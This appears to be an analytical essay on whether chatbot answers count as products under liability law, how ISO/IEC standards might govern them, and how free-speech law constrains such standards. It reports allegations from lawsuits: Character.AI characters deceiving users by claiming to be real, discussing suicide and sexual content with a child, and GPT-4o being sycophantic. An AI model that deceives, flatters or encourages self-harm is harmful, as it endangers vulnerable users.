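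In February 2026, ETUC reported that the committee was about to put a draft to a vote. The draft contains requirements for designing AI-enhanced nudges responsibly and indicators for organisations that use them. Such requirements could affect what a chatbot says without listing forbidden sentences. For example, a rule could allow a companion chatbot to respond to a goodbye once but not to plead with the user to stay, although no such rule is known to be in the draft. A laboratory could test compliance with such a rule by ending several hundred conversations and counting the pleas, but it would first have to define a plea.

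In February 2026, ETUC reported that the international AI committee had approved **ISO/IEC 26200** as a new project (NP 26200). The standard will define ways to test large language models, criteria for assessing their performance, and procedures for managing risk in fields such as healthcare and education. The published description doesn't include pass marks for the performance criteria. The committee could turn the criteria into limits by adding them, for example by requiring a medical chatbot to give the correct emergency advice in 99% of test cases.

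ISO/IEC 25389 addresses the risks of content and conduct on digital services, such as harassment on a social network. It grew out of work by the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, a group of technology companies, whose framework covers product development, governance, enforcement, improvement and transparency. The framework deals with how a company develops and enforces its rules, not what they should prohibit. A service that allows explicit sexual role play and one that bans it could therefore both follow the framework.

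ISO/IEC 23282, which JTC 21 is developing jointly with the international committee, does cover outputs. It includes methods, such as numerical scores, for evaluating how accurately a system processes language. But these methods assess whether the system does its job, so a chatbot could score well for accurately summarizing a suicide method even though the summary could cause harm.

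## Whether the law treats chatbot answers as products

Most technical standards are voluntary, so a standard's force depends largely on what happens to a company that ignores it. If an adapter injures someone, the manufacturer may have to pay damages, and failing to meet IEC 62368-1 would weaken its defence. In many American states, the injured person has to show that a safer design was feasible, and a standard that requires a second safeguard helps show this.

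Makers of physical products face strict liability, which can make them pay for an injury caused by a defect even if they took all possible care. But courts have long distinguished information from the product that carries it. If courts treat a chatbot's answer as only information, someone harmed by it may be unable to sue under product liability law, and a hazard-based standard for answers would lose much of its legal force.

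### The mushroom guide and the aeronautical charts

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, 1991), two mushroom enthusiasts sued the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. They had relied on the book to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They alleged that the book gave misleading information about how to identify the most deadly species.

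The court ruled for the publisher. It explained that the paper and print in a volume of Shakespeare's sonnets may be a product, but the ideas and expression are not. The judges feared that strict liability for words would discourage people from sharing ideas, even on practical subjects such as keeping bees. The plaintiffs suggested limiting liability to books that teach dangerous physical activities. The court replied that ideas are often closely linked to action, and declined to distinguish between books on how to exercise properly and books on how to live a good life.

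The plaintiffs had a stronger argument in rulings by several courts that treated aeronautical charts as products, including a chart that failed to show the highest land near a landing site. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit accepted those rulings but distinguished the charts from the mushroom guide. It considered a chart a highly technical tool, like a compass, and the guide more like a book on how to use a compass. The judges added that software might also resemble a compass if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

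The distinction does not depend on physical danger, since a chart is only a sheet of paper. As the court pointed out, product law covers a compass that leads someone over a cliff as well as one that explodes in their hand. A product can therefore cause an injury by misinforming its user, which is how a chatbot's answer would cause one.

A foraging guide is hard to distinguish from a flight chart, because a forager uses the guide to decide what to eat much as a pilot uses the chart to decide where to fly. They seem to differ only in degree, because the chart presents measured data that the pilot has little reason to question, while the guide explains a subject and leaves more to the reader's judgement.

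### What a chatbot's answer resembles

Whether an answer is more like a chart or a guide depends on what the user asked for. The comparisons in the table are hypothetical.

| Request | Harmful answer | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate a dose of 15 mg per kilogram for a child who weighs 12 kg | 1,800 mg instead of 180 mg | A chart, because a tool has produced a wrong result |
| Decide from a written description whether a mushroom is edible | A deadly species is safe | The guide |
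| Decide whether to tell the family about feeling hopeless | They would not understand | The guide, because the answer expresses an opinion |

The second answer would be more like the chart if it came from an app sold specifically to identify mushrooms from photographs. But a general chatbot can give all three answers within a minute, so a court could not easily put the whole chatbot in one category. A standard for calculations and technical data would fit the chart cases best, but it would leave out the emotional harm behind many of the lawsuits.

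A company could also argue that a chatbot provides a service, since it composes each answer for one person. Jeppesen, which published the charts, made a similar argument in *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983). The court replied that Jeppesen was ignoring the mass production of its charts, and contrasted them with architects' plans and other data supplied to individual clients. A chatbot resembles both, because millions of people use the same model but receive different answers.

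The court in *Winter* also rejected a negligence claim, on the grounds that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of its books. That reasoning fits chatbots less well, because Putnam neither wrote nor edited the encyclopedia, whereas OpenAI trains the model that writes ChatGPT's answers and tests how it behaves. The court also refused to require a warning, because the publisher would have had to investigate the text to know what to warn about. OpenAI has less need to investigate, because it has already measured how often its safeguards fail in long conversations.

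The ruling cites two older cases that matter to organisations that certify products or write standards. In one, a court held *Good Housekeeping* magazine liable for a defective product because the magazine had examined it and given it a seal of approval. In the other, a court found a truck association not liable for injuries from products built to standards it had published. If courts followed both decisions, UL Solutions might be liable for certifying a dangerous chatbot, but a committee that only wrote a weak standard might not be.

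### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with the service's invented characters. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had supplied Character Technologies with computing services and later licensed its model.

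In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was not a product and that the constitutional right to free speech protected its output. The court rejected most of their arguments in May 2025. At that stage it had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, so it did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused her son's death.

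The court agreed that ideas and words are generally not products. But it followed an earlier Florida case about the ride service Lyft, whose app had allegedly distracted a driver who then hit someone. The Lyft app counted as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not the ideas expressed in it. By the same reasoning, Garcia could bring product claims about Character.AI's design but not about the ideas its characters expressed.

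The table sorts some of her allegations by this test and adds the closest concept from hazard-based safety engineering.

| Allegation | Design or content | Closest concept in HBSE |
|---|---|---|
| The app did not confirm users' ages | Design | Missing installation safeguard |
| Users could not exclude indecent content | Design | Missing equipment safeguard |
| Users had no way to report problems | Design | No route to human supervision |
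| The characters imitated human mannerisms | Design | Hazard built into the product |
| The characters had sexual conversations with a child | Content | Harmful output |
| The characters made remarks about suicide | Content | Harmful output |

This suits HBSE well, because an engineer also looks for missing safeguards and does not need to decide whether each sentence is defective. The boundary between design and content is less clear than it looks in the table. Human mannerisms are a design choice, for example, but a character shows them through its words, such as "uhm", which are also content. The court also reasoned that the harmful conversations were only possible because of the alleged design defects. Almost any harmful answer results from some choice about training or filters, so a broad reading of that reasoning could turn every complaint about content into one about design.

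Garcia also sued for negligence, and the court let that claim proceed because the company had allegedly created a foreseeable risk and was in a position to control it. A standard could matter to that claim too, as evidence of what a careful company would have done. The court also let her pursue a claim that the characters deceived users by insisting they were real people.

The court dismissed only the mother's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically expect offensive physical contact in such a case, and the alleged conduct was directed at her son rather than at her. The company behind a chatbot that caused severe distress without physical injury might therefore escape liability under this part of Florida law, even if a psychologist could clearly show the harm.

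The court allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the model's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protects because they communicate ideas. The court wanted to know why words assembled by a language model also communicate ideas. It cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had questioned whether a platform's owners make an expressive choice when they let an AI decide which posts are hateful.

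The free speech organisation FIRE calls this analysis cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. FIRE supported an immediate appeal, but no appeal court ruled on the question because Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle in January 2026. The district court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms that the court documents do not disclose.

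The ruling therefore remains one trial court's view, which other judges can follow or ignore. Soon afterwards, the law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories of this kind might give plaintiffs false hope. He also saw a risk that lawsuits could overwhelm the AI industry.

### Claims against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents also bring product claims against OpenAI, under both strict liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn of the danger. Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) quotes the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users.

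Excessive agreement is a defect that a court following *Garcia* might recognise, because it is a tendency of the whole model rather than a particular idea. Engineers can measure it across thousands of conversations. OpenAI could still cite *Winter* and argue that agreeing with someone expresses an opinion. *Winter* applied California law, but a federal court decided it, so the state judges hearing the Raine case do not have to follow it.

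OpenAI has also denied that it had a duty to act in a Florida lawsuit, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it had no way of knowing about his plans and that the law did not oblige it to give a warning that might have stopped him. This argument is harder to make when a company's own monitoring has flagged the user, as the Raines allege happened in their case.

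On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states filed separately but used the same lawyers, and that their complaints share large passages of text. They mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting its products as safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. The states also say ChatGPT builds dependence by flattering users and imitating emotion.

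These suits rely on state consumer protection laws, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. A state can therefore accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public without first proving that a chatbot's answer is a product. The weakness is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less, without making its chatbot safer. But these laws could give voluntary standards some force, because a court could check whether a company had earned the UL Mark or AILuminate grade it advertised.

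Besides honest advertising, the states want financial penalties and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). If they won, judges might have to specify safeguards case by case, and courts in different states could order different ones. A common standard would help avoid this.

OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and its version of ChatGPT for teenagers. It said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

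The company told Levy that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average is of little use for judging how much time those most at risk spend on it. If 98 teenagers used ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and two used it for four hours, the average would be 14.6 minutes.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Texas sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

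### Europe and Britain

EU legislation partly settles whether the law treats chatbot answers as products. The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI systems, whether people install it or use it over the internet. The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It is less clear how it applies to a chatbot launched before that date and updated later.

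The directive also requires courts to presume that a product is defective if the injured person shows that it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, although the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. If the law required chatbots to have two safeguards against giving self-harm instructions, a claim would be much easier to prove when one was missing. A voluntary standard would not trigger the presumption.

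Personal injury under the directive includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. This sets a minimum level of severity, as the class 3 boundary does in IEC 62368-1. A teenager who developed an anxiety disorder could have a claim, but one who only felt sad for a few days or became attached to a chatbot probably would not. Whether harm qualifies would depend partly on diagnosis, which clinicians often disagree about.

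The directive nevertheless keeps the old distinction between information and its carrier. Its preamble states that information, such as the contents of e-books and media files, is not a product. The EU's highest court had reached a similar conclusion in 2021, in a case much like that of the mushroom guide. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have said minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

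A chatbot that gave the same advice would fall between these two rules, because the AI system is a product but the advice looks like information. The injured user would probably have to argue that the software malfunctioned. That argument would be easier to make if the chatbot gave a wrong answer to a question it normally answers correctly, and harder if it had accurately summarised a mistaken article.

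The EU also regulates ChatGPT as an online service. On 31 August 2026, it added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the services covered by its strictest online safety rules, as Chee (2026) reports in *EU landmark rules for ChatGPT give Singapore the blueprint*. These rules, part of the Digital Services Act, require very large services to assess and reduce the risks from their systems. Measures include age checks to keep children away from adult content.

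Unlike product liability, this regime does not require an injured person to prove a defect, so regulators can act before anyone sues. But it selects services for its strictest rules mainly by size, with a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. A small companion chatbot could therefore give more dangerous answers than ChatGPT and remain outside those rules. Under HBSE, by contrast, an adapter needs the same insulation however many people use it.

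Britain's product law still focuses on physical goods. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers set safety requirements for products, but only tangible ones. They could use it to regulate a teddy bear with a built-in chatbot, but not the same chatbot on a website. The strict liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, covers goods and electricity and does not mention software. In 2025, the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, announced a review of whether the 1987 Act suits digital products.

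In November 2026, MPs called for product-style safety tests for AI. The same limit would apply to tests of a chatbot on a website, so Parliament would have to widen the definition of a product or pass a separate law. A separate law might be simpler because it could name chatbots directly without changing the status of e-books and newspapers.

### Free speech and mandatory standards

In the United States, a mandatory standard for chatbot answers would face a constitutional objection even if courts treated chatbots as products. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to limit speech because of its content. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, reports that Character Technologies argued courts had consistently dismissed claims against media and technology companies on First Amendment grounds, including claims over suicides. The company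 also argued that the changes Garcia wanted would violate its users' right to receive speech.

The objection is stronger against a mandatory standard than against a lawsuit. A court awards damages for one injury after it has happened, whereas a standard would restrict answers to everyone in advance, including people at no risk. A company that feared penalties might stop its chatbot from discussing suicide or medicine at all. A government could also abuse a broad definition of psychological harm, for example by applying it to advice about abortion or criticism of a religion.

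FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) describes AI as an integral tool for communicating, finding information and creating knowledge. If AI output had no protection, a state could in principle ban a chatbot from criticising the governor. This concern applies whether or not a chatbot has rights of its own, because the user would lose access to the criticism.

Defenders of standards can reply that rules may target a product's design without restricting viewpoints. A limit on flashing images applies equally to a cartoon and a campaign advertisement. A one-hour session limit, an age check or a ban on reward points for longer use would apply whatever the chatbot was discussing. *Garcia* offers some support, since the court let product claims proceed when they concerned the app's design. In 2025 the Supreme Court also upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to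 check visitors' ages, although that ruling concerned material that is unlawful to give to children.

Design rules can still burden speech. A session limit, for example, would interrupt an adult who wants to spend three hours asking about constitutional law. American courts generally judge such rules less strictly than rules about content, but the government still has to show that they serve an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. A time limit for adults would be difficult to defend because the evidence linking hours of use to harm is weak.

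The reply is weaker the more directly a standard regulates the answer itself. Most people would want a rule that lets a chatbot discourage suicide but not encourage it, but that rule permits one view and forbids the opposite one. Minnesota's highest court faced a similar problem in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), in which a man had urged people he met online to end their lives. The court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld its ban on assisting one.

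If other courts applied that distinction to chatbots, a standard could more easily require safeguards against practical help with suicide than against validating someone's despair. But the speaker in Minnesota was human, and a court that decided a chatbot's output was not speech might allow both requirements, unless it gave more weight to the user's right to receive the answer.

A standard could also require a company to state which harmful answers its safeguards should stop, test those safeguards and publish the failure rate. The company would keep more control over what its chatbot says, and the government would regulate the testing. But this would not entirely remove the constitutional problem, because a rule can also violate the First Amendment by forcing a company to publish statements it disputes. The standard would also share a weakness with Singapore's info cards and Europe's draft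 risk management standard, because a company could choose an easy target and meet it.
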